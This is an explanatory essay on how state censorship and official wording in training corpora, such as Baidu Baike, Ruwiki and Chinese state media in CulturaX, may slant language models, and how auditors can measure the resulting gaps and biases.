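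At those rates, 200 English texts would count as 2 to 12 Chinese ones, and the critical share would rise from 7.7% to between 7.9% and 9.2%, not to 25%. This estimate is rough because it applies a result about facts to views.

The main cause seems to be that the two languages use different tokens. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English with separate tokens, facts did not carry over between the copies at all. Simplified and Traditional Chinese share many characters, so text from Taiwan should help a mainland user more than English text does. However, the experiment did not include Chinese.

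Enough English mentions can make up for how little each one adds in Chinese. If the ratio held for large numbers, 10,000 English mentions of the 1989 protests would be worth 90 to 590 Chinese ones, but 50 English mentions of a provincial strike would be worth three at most. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a model trained on Persian text with all mentions of certain subjects removed and English text left unchanged. For facts the model answered correctly in English, it picked the right answer in Persian 41.5% of the time for world-famous subjects and 25% of the time for Iranian ones, which is about what a model with no Persian training scored on the Iranian ones by guessing. The typical Iranian subject appeared 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 times for the typical world-famous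 one.

Scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found that large models were still 12 to 13 points more likely to answer a question correctly when it was in the same script as the source of the fact.

A model might also work out a missing fact from related ones. For example, if a censor has deleted the date of a protest, a model might infer it from one text that says the protest began the day after a certain funeral and another that gives the date of the funeral. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that models can sometimes infer censored information from hints scattered over many training documents, but not reliably. Two-step questions are hard for models that answer immediately. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters could not reliably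 beat guessing on a simple two-step question about birth years, even when given all the facts. Models that reason in writing before they answer should do better, but they still need both facts.

Later training can add missing facts directly, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that teaching a model new facts lowered its accuracy on other facts it already knew by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. Training only on known facts had no such effect. Later training also works worst for the facts that most need adding. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that continued pretraining on new documents learned little about names that had been rare in the original corpus, and soon lost most of what they did learn. Giving a model the relevant document along with the question avoids these problems, if an uncensored document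 exists.

### What an auditor should look for

If facts are missing from the training text, the model should fail mostly on sensitive facts that are also rare in other languages. An auditor can collect such facts from an uncensored source and pair each with a harmless fact from the same place and period that is mentioned about as often in English. For example, a strike in a provincial town could be paired with the opening of a bridge there. A weak model or a language barrier should affect both kinds of fact about equally, so worse results on the sensitive ones suggest that text is missing or that the developer added a restriction later.

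A model may answer a question wrongly even if it has learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue. The best models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. An auditor should therefore try the original passage, multiple-choice questions and written reasoning before concluding that a fact is missing. It also helps to compare a small and a large model trained on the same corpus. The larger model is more likely to know a rare fact, but size alone makes no difference if every trace of the fact is gone.

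Slanted associations should show up as a shift towards the permitted view on censored topics, with little or no shift on topics such as football. The auditor should measure the shift in odds rather than percentage points. The 18-fold ratio from the example would cut a critical share of 90% to 33% and one of 20% to 1.4%, so the first drop looks three times as large even though the censorship is equally selective. Because models exaggerate majorities, the auditor should compare two models, or one model on two sets of topics, rather than estimate the keep rates from the answers. If possible, the auditor should also test the model from before post-training.

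Deleting political texts removes too little of a corpus to lower a model's general ability, which should show up as worse results on neutral tasks. If texts about the protest make up 0.1% of a corpus and 61% of them disappear, the corpus shrinks by only 0.06%. According to Gu and colleagues, even Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the training tokens for OLMo 2, an open model trained mostly on English. Wikipedia's share may be much larger in a language with little other text.

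A model that does badly on neutral tasks in Chinese therefore probably has a problem other than censorship, such as too little Chinese text of any kind or poor filtering. An auditor should suspect censorship only if the amount of neutral writing also fell after a block or a new law.

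## Measure what is missing from the training text

An auditor who can read a training corpus can look for gaps in it before testing any model. Developers of the leading models keep their corpora private, so researchers have mostly studied encyclopedias and public collections built from Common Crawl. Some researchers compare a censored text with an uncensored one, which can reveal a gap. Others count pages from state websites or search for official wording, but these methods can't identify what is missing.

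### Match articles between encyclopedias

The simplest method is to look up a list of one encyclopedia's titles in another. The result depends heavily on the list. Citizen Lab took the 5,143 keywords for its 2013 comparison from five overlapping lists: 282 pages that Chinese Wikipedia locked, 489 from a watchlist of censored Wikipedia pages, 995 of the most viewed pages that April, 3,470 that readers opened during two particular hours in August, and 840 terms that Sina Weibo blocked. Hudong had a match for 3,539 of the keywords, about as many as Baidu Baike.

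The script found no match on either mainland site for the main article on the 1989 protests, the banned religious movement Falun Gong, or Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. But it also found no match for *Iron Man 3*, parallel computing or gas planets. Chinese Wikipedia often uses Taiwanese titles for films. When Citizen Lab searched for *500 Days of Summer* by hand, it found the film on both mainland sites under another name. *Iron Man 3* is probably also listed under a different title.

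Computer scientists at Tsinghua University had already measured how well title matching works, using English Wikipedia and the two mainland encyclopedias. More than 99% of the pairs it found were correct, but it found only 32% of the pairs that existed. Matching within one language should do much better, and the script also followed redirects and search results. Still, title matching usually errs by overlooking an article that exists, which looks exactly like censorship. Only 2,080 of the 3,600 Baidu Baike matches had exactly the same title, and if some of the other 1,520 were really about something else, the script counted missing articles as present.

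An auditor can deal with some of this by searching for each title in both scripts and under its mainland name, then comparing the share missing from each list. If 60% of the terms blocked on Weibo were missing but only 20% of the popular pages, that would be better evidence of censorship than one figure for the whole sample. Some of the difference would still have nothing to do with censorship, because Weibo's blocked terms include insults and slang that Chinese Wikipedia redirects to an ordinary article, and another encyclopedia could reasonably have no entry for them.

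A matching title also doesn't show what the article leaves out. Other text in the corpus may cover what Baidu Baike omits, so the auditor still has to search the rest of the corpus for the missing names.

### Compare an edited copy with its original

An article may be missing because nobody wanted to write it, rather than because of censorship. Comparing an edited copy of an encyclopedia with the original avoids this problem, because the original shows the text before someone changed it.

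Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki in June 2023 as a copy of Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors then changed articles to comply with Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,925,452 Ruwiki pages with their originals.

Every saved version of a Wikipedia page has an identification number. The researchers took the latest Ruwiki version of each page and looked for its number in the page's history on Wikipedia. If the number was there, Ruwiki had copied the page without changing it. If not, they found the last version that both sites shared and compared Ruwiki's text with it sentence by sentence, so that later edits by Wikipedia's volunteers didn't count as changes by Ruwiki.

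Between May and September 2023, Ruwiki's editors changed 33,664 pages, or 1.75%. Ruwiki deleted or restricted access to another 17,745 pages (0.92%). The rest were exact copies. Only a little over half of the changed pages had different text. The others differed in things like references, images and formatting.

The changed pages make up 1.75% of pages but about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, so readers would come across them disproportionately often. That matters less for training, where a popular page counts no more than an unpopular one of the same length. The changes were also very concentrated. Ruwiki's editors altered 77.5% of the pages linked to both Russia and Ukraine.

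Trokhymovych and colleagues sorted the changes by subject. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to summarise the edits to 30,599 pages, then grouped similar summaries.

| Kind of change | Share of the pages |
|---|---|
| Territory reassigned from Ukraine to Russia | 24.2% |
| Templates, outdated references and other page data | 18.2% |
| Labels for places, cultural topics and adult content | 11.8% |
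| Wording about the war in Ukraine | 11.2% |
| Removal of a notice urging caution when editing | 10.4% |
| Descriptions of sanctions | 8.2% |
| Labels for Russian law on medicines | 5.3% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

About 44% of these pages, roughly 13,400 or 0.7% of the encyclopedia, concern territory, the war or sanctions. One of them changed the location of a lake in the Dnipro delta from "Kherson region, Ukraine" to "Kherson region of Russia", so a model trained on it would learn a different location for the lake. The entry on Vladimir Samokish still mentions the sanctions against him but no longer gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason. It contains no false statement, but a model trained on it would be less likely to connect the sanctions with the invasion.

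The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o mini also named the groups and judged whether each page belonged in its group. At first it accepted 78.1% of the pages overall, but 1.6% of those in the LGBT group. After the researchers had it reassign the pages it had rejected, it accepted 92%. Simple counts that don't depend on the model's judgement also show how much of the editing concerned Ukraine. For example, Ruwiki's editors deleted mentions of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, from 2,358 pages.

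The comparison misses any pages that Ruwiki added, because the list of titles came from Wikipedia. It also covers only the site's first few months. More importantly, it treats Russian Wikipedia as the uncensored text. If volunteers in Russia were already avoiding a subject for fear of prosecution, the subject is missing from both versions and the comparison finds no difference.

Medeyko has announced plans to use Ruwiki to train language models. A developer who added it to a corpus that already contained Russian Wikipedia would probably remove duplicate pages first. This would delete many of the unchanged copies and leave the pages Ruwiki's editors had changed, so the altered pages could make up much more than 1.75% of what remained from Ruwiki.

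### Count pages from known sources

Encyclopedias are a small part of most corpora. To check the rest, an auditor can list websites that a government runs or controls and search the corpus for their addresses. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 326 domains known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found text from 325 of them.

This shows that a developer who trains on Common Crawl without removing such sites will almost certainly include Chinese state text. It doesn't show how much, because a site with one page in the crawl counts the same as a site with a million. Common Crawl is also so large that a list of 326 well-known Chinese cooking sites might well give a similar result.

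Waight and colleagues counted web addresses in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a cleaned public corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages built from Common Crawl. Chinese government and court domains supplied 1.65% of the documents, about 41 times as many as Wikipedia, which supplied 0.0402%.

That comparison probably makes Wikipedia look rarer than it is. CulturaX's creators removed duplicates, so if another site had copied a Wikipedia article, they may have kept the copy and dropped the original. When Waight and colleagues searched for the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles instead of the address, they matched 0.13% of the documents, about three times as many as the address search had. Both counts leave out Wikipedia text in Traditional characters. Searching by address can also overcount, because a page's address sometimes contains the address of another site.

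State media text makes up a much larger share of the web in some smaller languages. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, another collection of filtered web pages, and found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of the text in Uyghur. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets whose editing the government controls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. That share could have risen because controlled outlets published more, or because publicly funded broadcasters with independent editors stopped crawlers from collecting their pages.

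A low count can be just as misleading, because the developer may have removed the pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers used lists of banned domains to remove Russian state propaganda, partly because the European Union had banned several Russian state outlets in 2022. Someone who counted sources in the finished corpus would find few pages from these outlets, but Russian censorship would not be the reason. The auditor needs to count sources in the crawl both before and after the developer filters it.

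### Search for reused wording

Counting web addresses misses state text that other websites have copied. Waight and colleagues argue that this indirect influence has received too little attention. Public debate has mostly focused on governments and companies that control a model directly, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model, released in January 2025, gave answers that closely followed Beijing's preferences. But a government that controls the press can also affect models built abroad, perhaps without meaning to. Users of those models then get the government's wording without any sign of where it came from.

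The first of the paper's six studies is a search for such wording in CulturaX, and the other five test what models do with it. The researchers started with two collections of state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the central government, and the other 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. After removing duplicates, they had about 622,000 articles to compare with 189 million Chinese documents.

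They split each text into overlapping sequences of five words. "China is a large country in Asia", for instance, gives three: "China is a large country", "is a large country in" and "a large country in Asia". Two people writing independently will often use the same words but seldom the same five in a row, at least not many times. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of texts:

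$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the numbers of times sequence $i$ occurs in the two texts. The result is 0 if the texts share no sequence and 1 if they are identical. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the formula reduces to the number of shared sequences divided by $\sqrt{n_a n_b}$, where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of sequences in each text.

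Waight and colleagues counted a pair as a match if the similarity was at least 0.2. An article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would need to share 120 sequences, because $\sqrt{400 \times 900} = 600$ and 20% of 600 is 120. The page would have to repeat 30% of the article's sequences.

To check the cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Both saw it more often at higher similarities. Most matches were partial. The web pages often combined several texts, and only some passages overlapped with the state article.

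The search matched over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Even if 14% of the matches were wrong, the rate would still be about 1.4%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to 1.64%. A model trained on this corpus would therefore encounter official wording much more often in text about Chinese politics than in text about football.

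The same search for Wikipedia articles matched 0.13% of the documents, about a twelfth as many, although the two collections were of similar size. This figure is a fairer comparison for the 1.64% than Wikipedia's 0.04%, because it comes from the same method. By either measure, Chinese Wikipedia is a very small part of the corpus, so it can do little to balance the official wording.

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a fiction-reading site. Waight and colleagues warn that their list of 3,383 news websites is probably incomplete. But if the 12.2% figure is roughly right, blocking all the government sites and every news site on the list would still leave about 2.7 million matched documents in the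 corpus.

A match doesn't prove that someone copied a particular article. Chinese officials and journalists repeat the same set phrases in many documents, and the researchers think this repetition explains more of the matches than direct reprinting does. The 1.64% is therefore best read as a measure of official wording. When the researchers repeated the search with 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the state television news, the match rates were higher for every keyword, including football and the weather. Xinhua covers all kinds of subjects, so these extra matches are not necessarily political.

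The method also can't detect paraphrased official arguments, and it can miss an exact copy on a very long page. If a page of $N$ sequences contains a whole article of $n$ sequences, the similarity is $\sqrt{n/N}$, which falls below 0.2 once the page is more than 25 times as long as the article. The two collections also cover only a small part of what the Chinese state publishes or influences.

### Why absent text needs an outside reference

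Counting sources and searching for wording both start with a known address or a known text, and for deleted text there is often neither.

Deletion may partly explain a high share of official wording, since removing criticism shifts the balance just as adding praise does. If 24 of 300 documents about a political leader use official wording and censors delete 200 of the others, the share rises from 8% to 24%. The rates of up to 23.98% in CulturaX could come from a large volume of official text, the removal of other text, or both.

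To tell these apart, an auditor needs an estimate of what people would have written without censorship. One way is to count texts on sensitive and harmless subjects in the corpus and in an uncensored collection, and then compare the proportions:

$$\frac{c_s / r_s}{c_h / r_h}$$

Here $c$ is the number of texts in the corpus, $r$ is the number in the reference collection, and $s$ and $h$ stand for the sensitive and harmless subjects. If the reference covers both subjects in the same proportion that uncensored writers would have, the result is the keep rate for the sensitive texts divided by the keep rate for the harmless ones.

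For example, suppose Taiwanese newspapers have 500 articles on strikes in mainland China and 500 on new bridges there, while the mainland pages in a corpus include 40 on strikes and 2,000 on bridges. The result is (40/500) / (2,000/500), or 2%, so texts about strikes would be 50 times less likely to survive than texts about bridges.

But Taiwanese journalists may find mainland strikes more interesting than mainland bridges. If uncensored mainland writers would have written five texts about bridges for every one about strikes, the correct figure is 10%, not 2%. The auditor can reduce this error by using several references that favor different topics, such as Chinese Wikipedia, foreign newspapers and old crawls of mainland sites. If all of them show a large gap, censorship is a much more likely explanation. But all of them will miss a local strike if nobody outside the town reported it and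 people there were afraid to write about it.

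## Compare models trained on a censored and an uncensored encyclopedia

In 2021, Yang and Roberts used Chinese Wikipedia as an outside reference for Baidu Baike. They compared what word embeddings had learned from each encyclopedia, rather than counting missing articles. Much of the research on censorship and language models grew out of this experiment. The embeddings, which date from 2018, are far simpler than today's chatbots because they give each word one fixed list of numbers and can't write a sentence. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of encyclopedia can change a model's associations, but it is not direct evidence about any model people use now.

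### Words as arrows

Word2Vec, the program that produced the embeddings, starts by giving every word random numbers. It then goes through the text, repeatedly adjusting them so that each word's numbers better predict the words around it.

The real embeddings have 300 numbers per word. If each word had only two, it could be drawn on paper as an arrow from (0, 0) to the point with those coordinates. Cosine similarity, which Waight and colleagues used to compare texts, also measures how closely the directions of two arrows match. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For two arrows of length 1, it is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

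Suppose two embeddings both represent "stability" as (1, 0) and "chaos" as (0, 1). In the first, "democracy" is (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity is 0.8 to "stability" and 0.6 to "chaos", a difference of +0.2. In the second, "democracy" is (0.6, 0.8), and the difference is −0.2. "Democracy" therefore has a more positive association in the first embedding. Doubling its vector there to (1.6, 1.2) would not change the similarities, because they depend only on the vectors' directions.

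### Choosing the words and centring the embeddings

Yang and Roberts used existing embeddings from *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations* (2018). Li, Zhao and colleagues trained them by running Word2Vec with the same settings on 745 million tokens of Baidu Baike and 223 million tokens of Chinese Wikipedia. They first converted all the text to Simplified characters, so the script can't explain any difference between the two embeddings. They also trained an embedding on seven decades of the *People's Daily*, which Yang and Roberts used as a benchmark for official text.

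The comparison covers ten categories of target words. For most of them, three native speakers agreed on one representative word, such as "election". The researchers then took the 50 closest words from each encyclopedia's embedding and kept the synonyms and narrower terms. They dropped words that were too specific, such as "Japanese Diet". For historical events and for people the Communist Party denounces, they listed names. The final lists run from 8 words for the party to 43 for its leaders.

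They compared these target words with two lists of positive and negative words. The first reflects the party's message that China is stable and prosperous while Western democracies are chaotic and in decline. It has 16 positive words, such as "stability" and "prosperity", and 16 negative ones, such as "turmoil" and "recession". The second is a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words.

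Two embeddings may also be centred in different places, which distorts the angles. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, with a similarity of 0. If we add 10 to every number, they become (11, 10) and (10, 11), and their similarity rises to 0.995, although their tips are as far apart as before. To prevent this, Yang and Roberts rescaled each of the 300 dimensions by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

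They then gave each target word $t$ a score:

$$s(t) = \bar{c}_{+}(t) - \bar{c}_{-}(t)$$

Here $\bar{c}_{+}(t)$ is the word's average cosine similarity to the positive words on a list, and $\bar{c}_{-}(t)$ is its average similarity to the negative ones. The effect size for a category is the average score with Baidu Baike minus the average score with Wikipedia, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

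A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the difference. The researchers repeatedly shuffled the encyclopedia labels on each target word's numbers and recalculated the difference. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference was at least as far in the expected direction as the original difference.

### What changed and what didn't

Positive numbers in the table mean that the words had more positive associations in the model trained on Baidu Baike than in the one trained on Wikipedia. The p-values are in brackets, and the rows are ordered by the effect on the propaganda-related words.

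| Category | Expected | Propaganda-related words | General words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party (CCP) | + | +1.05 (0.02) | +1.39 (<0.01) |
| Social control | + | +0.70 (0.04) | +0.68 (0.01) |
| Party leaders | + | +0.59 (<0.01) | +1.17 (<0.01) |
| Historical events | + | +0.14 (0.19) | +0.27 (0.01) |
| Surveillance | + | +0.09 (0.32) | +0.73 (<0.01) |
| Elections | − | −0.27 (0.13) | −0.33 (0.05) |
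| Democracy | − | −0.50 (0.05) | −0.56 (0.03) |
| Freedom | − | −0.62 (0.01) | +0.06 (0.60) |
| Collective action | − | −0.66 (<0.01) | −0.09 (0.34) |
| Denounced figures | − | −0.91 (<0.01) | +0.50 (0.99) |

Eighteen of the 20 results have the expected sign. The largest effects are for the party and its leaders, so praise for them is more visible than hostility to democracy. An effect of −0.50 leaves a lot of overlap between the two embeddings' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random democracy word from the Baidu Baike embedding would score below a random one from the Wikipedia embedding about 64% of the time.

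Freedom and collective action are clearly more negative in the model trained on Baidu Baike only when measured with the propaganda-related list. Baidu Baike's text seems to connect protest with instability more than Wikipedia's does, but doesn't seem to connect it with bad things in general any more than Wikipedia's does. This pattern fits the party's message better than a general dislike of protest would.

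The result for democracy is a little surprising, because the party also uses the word approvingly. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI, raised this in a GovAI talk, *Margaret Roberts & Jeffrey Ding on Censorship's Implications for Artificial Intelligence*. "Democracy" is second on the party's list of 12 core values and appears on banners in Chinese cities. But the category also includes terms the party doesn't put on banners, such as "multi-party system" and "democratic movement", so the average may hide differences between terms.

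The *People's Daily* gave similar results for most categories, including −0.40 for democracy and +1.39 for the party on the propaganda-related list. Baidu Baike therefore differs from Wikipedia in these categories much as a state newspaper does.

The p-values are probably too low, since the words in a category are not independent. Several of the collective action words mean "demonstration", and "freedom and democracy" counts in two categories. The study also used only one embedding per encyclopedia. Word2Vec starts from random numbers, so another run on the same text would give slightly different results, and the permutation test doesn't measure that variation.

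### Names that Baidu Baike rarely mentions

The denounced figures have strongly negative associations on one list (−0.91) but positive ones on the other (+0.50). Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contains too little text about these people for their names to have reliable associations. To check, they used Google to count the pages that linked to each of 18 figures. Chinese Wikipedia had more of these pages than Baidu Baike for two thirds of the figures, despite having a sixteenth as many entries.

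The category also mixes dissidents such as Liu Xiaobo and Ai Weiwei with two former presidents of Taiwan and the Gang of Four, the leaders whom the party blames for the Cultural Revolution. Official histories discuss the Gang of Four at length, so a shortage of text can hardly explain the result for them.

Ding asked why anyone should expect negative associations for people whom censors have erased, since a name with no text should be roughly neutral. Sparse text would more likely make the scores erratic. But random errors should mostly cancel out over about 20 names, so something systematic is probably involved as well.

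One candidate is word frequency. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) randomly shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia and trained embeddings on the result. Shuffling removed any meaningful associations, yet frequent words still had similar embeddings. They also removed sentences containing "he" from the original text until the word was about a thousand times rarer. With GloVe, another embedding program, "war" and "battle" could then appear female-associated on a score like Yang and Roberts's. In the version of Word2Vec that Li, Zhao and colleagues used, the distortion mainly affected very common words.

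Differences in word frequency can produce a convincing but false result. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained embeddings on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Their score for hostility towards Black names correlated at 0.23 with a separate psychological measure of racial bias. When they controlled for how often Black names appeared, the correlation fell to 0.06, which chance could explain. Embeddings tend to group rare words with negative ones, so the names scored as more negative where people used them less.

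Yang and Roberts did not control for frequency. If Baidu Baike mentions the party more often than Wikipedia does and freedom of assembly less often, frequency could account for part of both results. Censorship might well have caused that difference, but then the score would partly measure missing text rather than slanted text. The frequency of the attribute words matters too, since *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that choosing ones of unequal frequency can make a word look biased in either direction. The positive propaganda-related words include "development", which is very common in Chinese official writing, while one of the negative ones is a literary idiom for people who have no means of living. Using the same list for both encyclopedias removes only some of this problem.

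This method works worst for the people whom censors have removed most thoroughly, because a name that is missing from either embedding can't be compared. Yang and Roberts lost six target words this way. The published settings of Li, Zhao and colleagues ignore any word that occurs fewer than 50 times.

### Sorting headlines with each encyclopedia

Yang and Roberts also tested whether the different associations affected a practical task, sorting news headlines into good and bad news. Software that does this can help a news app recommend stories or an analyst predict share prices.

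The researchers took 5,000 random headlines from the Chinese news platform Toutiao and had two native speakers label each one positive, negative or neutral. Removing duplicates left 4,984 for training. For the test, they collected 12,628 headlines containing their target words from Google News in July and August 2020 and labelled them the same way. The training headlines covered many subjects, while the test headlines were mostly about politics, much as would happen if a company built a general product and people used it to read political news.

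The researchers represented each headline as a single list of numbers, the average of its words' embeddings. They trained three kinds of classifier (naive Bayes, a support vector machine and TextCNN, a small neural network) separately with each encyclopedia's embeddings. The headlines and labels were identical, so any difference between two classifiers of the same kind had to come from the embeddings or from randomness in TextCNN's training, which they reduced by averaging ten runs.

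The main results leave out neutral headlines, which were harder to classify. That leaves 2,642 headlines for training and 9,204 for testing.

| Classifier | Accuracy with Baidu Baike | Accuracy with Wikipedia | Shift on freedom | Shift on collective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.83% | 76.29% | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 77.12% | 76.68% | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| TextCNN | 82.84% | 81.60% | −0.04 | −0.05 |

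To calculate the shifts, the researchers subtracted the human label from the predicted one and compared the results for the two encyclopedias. In the talk at GovAI, Roberts described a scale on which positive headlines count as +1 and negative ones as −1. Changing one headline from positive to negative moves the total by 2, so a shift of −0.13 means that about 6.5 more headlines in every 100 were classified as negative with Baidu Baike. For TextCNN, the difference is 2 to 2.5 headlines in every 100.

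One of these headlines was "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does". The human label was positive. Naive Bayes also labeled it positive when it used Wikipedia's embeddings, but negative when it used Baidu Baike's. Another headline blamed freedom for the spread of cancel culture, and its human label was negative. The classifier labeled that one correctly with Baidu Baike's embeddings but wrongly labeled it positive with Wikipedia's.

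Headlines about party leaders shifted the other way, by +0.06 with all three classifiers. Headlines about social control and surveillance showed no clear shift, although the embeddings had shown large differences on at least one of the word lists. A difference between embeddings therefore doesn't always affect the software that uses them.

The shifts also get smaller as the classifiers get better. In the appendix analysis, which includes neutral headlines, the best classifier, TextCNN, shows no shift on collective action (0.00), and its shifts on freedom (−0.03) and democracy (−0.02) could be due to chance. Its shift in favour of party leaders remains, at +0.08. Yang and Roberts write that including neutral headlines leaves their conclusions "largely intact". That is true for the two simpler classifiers, but the TextCNN results are weak evidence of a bias against democratic ideas.

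### The same accuracy with different errors

Two models can have the same accuracy and still treat a subject differently. For example, two models might each label 50 positive and 50 negative headlines about protests and get 20 wrong. The first labels 15 of the positive headlines negative and 5 of the negative ones positive. The second does the reverse. Both are 80% accurate, but the first labels 60 headlines negative and the second only 40. An app that hides bad news would show fewer stories about protests if it used the first model.

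An ordinary accuracy test is therefore a poor way to look for censorship bias. A developer choosing an encyclopedia by accuracy alone would have picked Baidu Baike, which scored at most about one point higher, and would not have detected the shift from the scores.

Baidu Baike's lead was larger in the analogy tests that Li, Zhao and colleagues ran in 2018. In these tests, a program sees one pair, such as a country and its capital, and has to complete another of the same kind. On questions about meaning, programs trained on Baidu Baike were right 32.7% of the time, compared with 23.6% for Wikipedia and 45.5% for the *People's Daily*, which supplied slightly less text than Baidu Baike. The program trained on the *People's Daily* did very well on geography, but it got only 1.9% of history questions right, such as matching emperors to dynasties, compared with 34.5% for Baidu Baike. So a state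 newspaper's value as training text can depend heavily on the subject being tested, perhaps simply because of which subjects its journalists cover.

None of these tests suggests that censorship lowered general ability. The political scientist Rory Truex, who interviewed Roberts in 2026, reports in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that she also thinks current Chinese models perform extremely well on scientific and other non-political questions.

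Censorship may, however, make AI worse at political tasks. Eddie Yang, co-author of the 2021 experiment, argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people living under repression leave less useful information in the data from which AI learns. An abstract of his study in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that AI was less accurate at censoring where there had been more censorship before, especially in a crisis. If people are afraid to write sensitive posts, a program has few examples from which to learn to recognize them.

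### Can we blame censorship for the difference?

Yang and Roberts say that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. The Baidu Baike text was more than three times as long. Many of Chinese Wikipedia's authors live in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and would probably write about elections differently from people in Wuhan even without censorship. The two sites may also cover different subjects in different styles. All ten categories were political, so the study lacks a comparison on topics like football or cooking, which would show how much the encyclopedias differ for reasons other than censorship.

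A general difference in tone between the encyclopedias can't explain the pattern, because it would have moved every category in the same direction, but democracy moved down and the party moved up.

Differing opinions are a more serious alternative explanation. Roberts and Yang tested it by surveying about 1,000 people in mainland China, as Roberts explained in the talk at GovAI. For each target word, respondents chose between the closest attribute word in the Baidu Baike embedding and the closest one in the Wikipedia embedding. They did not consistently prefer either encyclopedia's word, whereas they should usually have preferred Baidu Baike's if it simply reflected mainland opinion.

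The survey makes the alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out. People who write encyclopedia entries are not a random sample of the population, and some respondents may not have answered frankly about the party. Opinion also depends on censorship, because most respondents had grown up with censored news. Yang and Roberts similarly argue that censorship affects who becomes an editor, what editors know and what they are willing to contribute. Some of the differences between editors are therefore effects of censorship, and a study that removed them all would underestimate its influence.

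Censorship probably caused part of the difference, because the pattern matches known propaganda so closely. The experiment can't measure how large that part is, so −0.50 is the gap between the two encyclopedias, not the effect of censorship.

### A cleaner comparison

Ding suggested using posts from the social network Sina Weibo. Researchers have saved posts before censors deleted them, so one could train a model on all the posts from some period and another on only those that survived. The two collections would then differ in authors, subjects and style only because of the deletions. Roberts liked the idea but pointed out that it misses self-censorship, since posts that nobody dared to write are absent from both collections.

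A researcher who wanted to stay with the two encyclopedias could still improve the comparison a great deal:

- Use only articles on subjects that both encyclopedias cover, and cut the longer collection to the length of the shorter one. This matters more now, since Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, puts Baidu Baike at over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia at 1.3 million.
- Train several models on each collection, to see how much the results vary by chance.
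- Include harmless categories, and compare words that are about equally frequent in both collections.

Matching the collections article by article would remove one effect of censorship, the absence of whole articles, because a subject with no Baidu Baike entry would drop out of both. The researcher should report results with and without the matching. Ruwiki and Russian Wikipedia would make a better pair, because most of their pages are identical and the rest differ through known edits. But Ruwiki's editors changed so few pages that any effect might be hard to detect on subjects other than Ukraine.

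Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using a newer model and American partisan text instead of censored text. They took RoBERTa, a language model that represents a word differently depending on its sentence, and continued its pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, in collections of about the same size. They then trained each version to recognise hate speech, using the same labels. Overall accuracy was again almost equal, between 88.3% and 88.8% on one test. The versions trained on left-leaning text were generally better at recognising hatred of Black and LGBTQ people, and those trained on right-leaning text tended to do better when the targets were men or white people. The differences were often only a point or two. Almost equal accuracy with different errors therefore also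 occurs in models more advanced than Word2Vec, and doesn't depend on one encyclopedia being larger.

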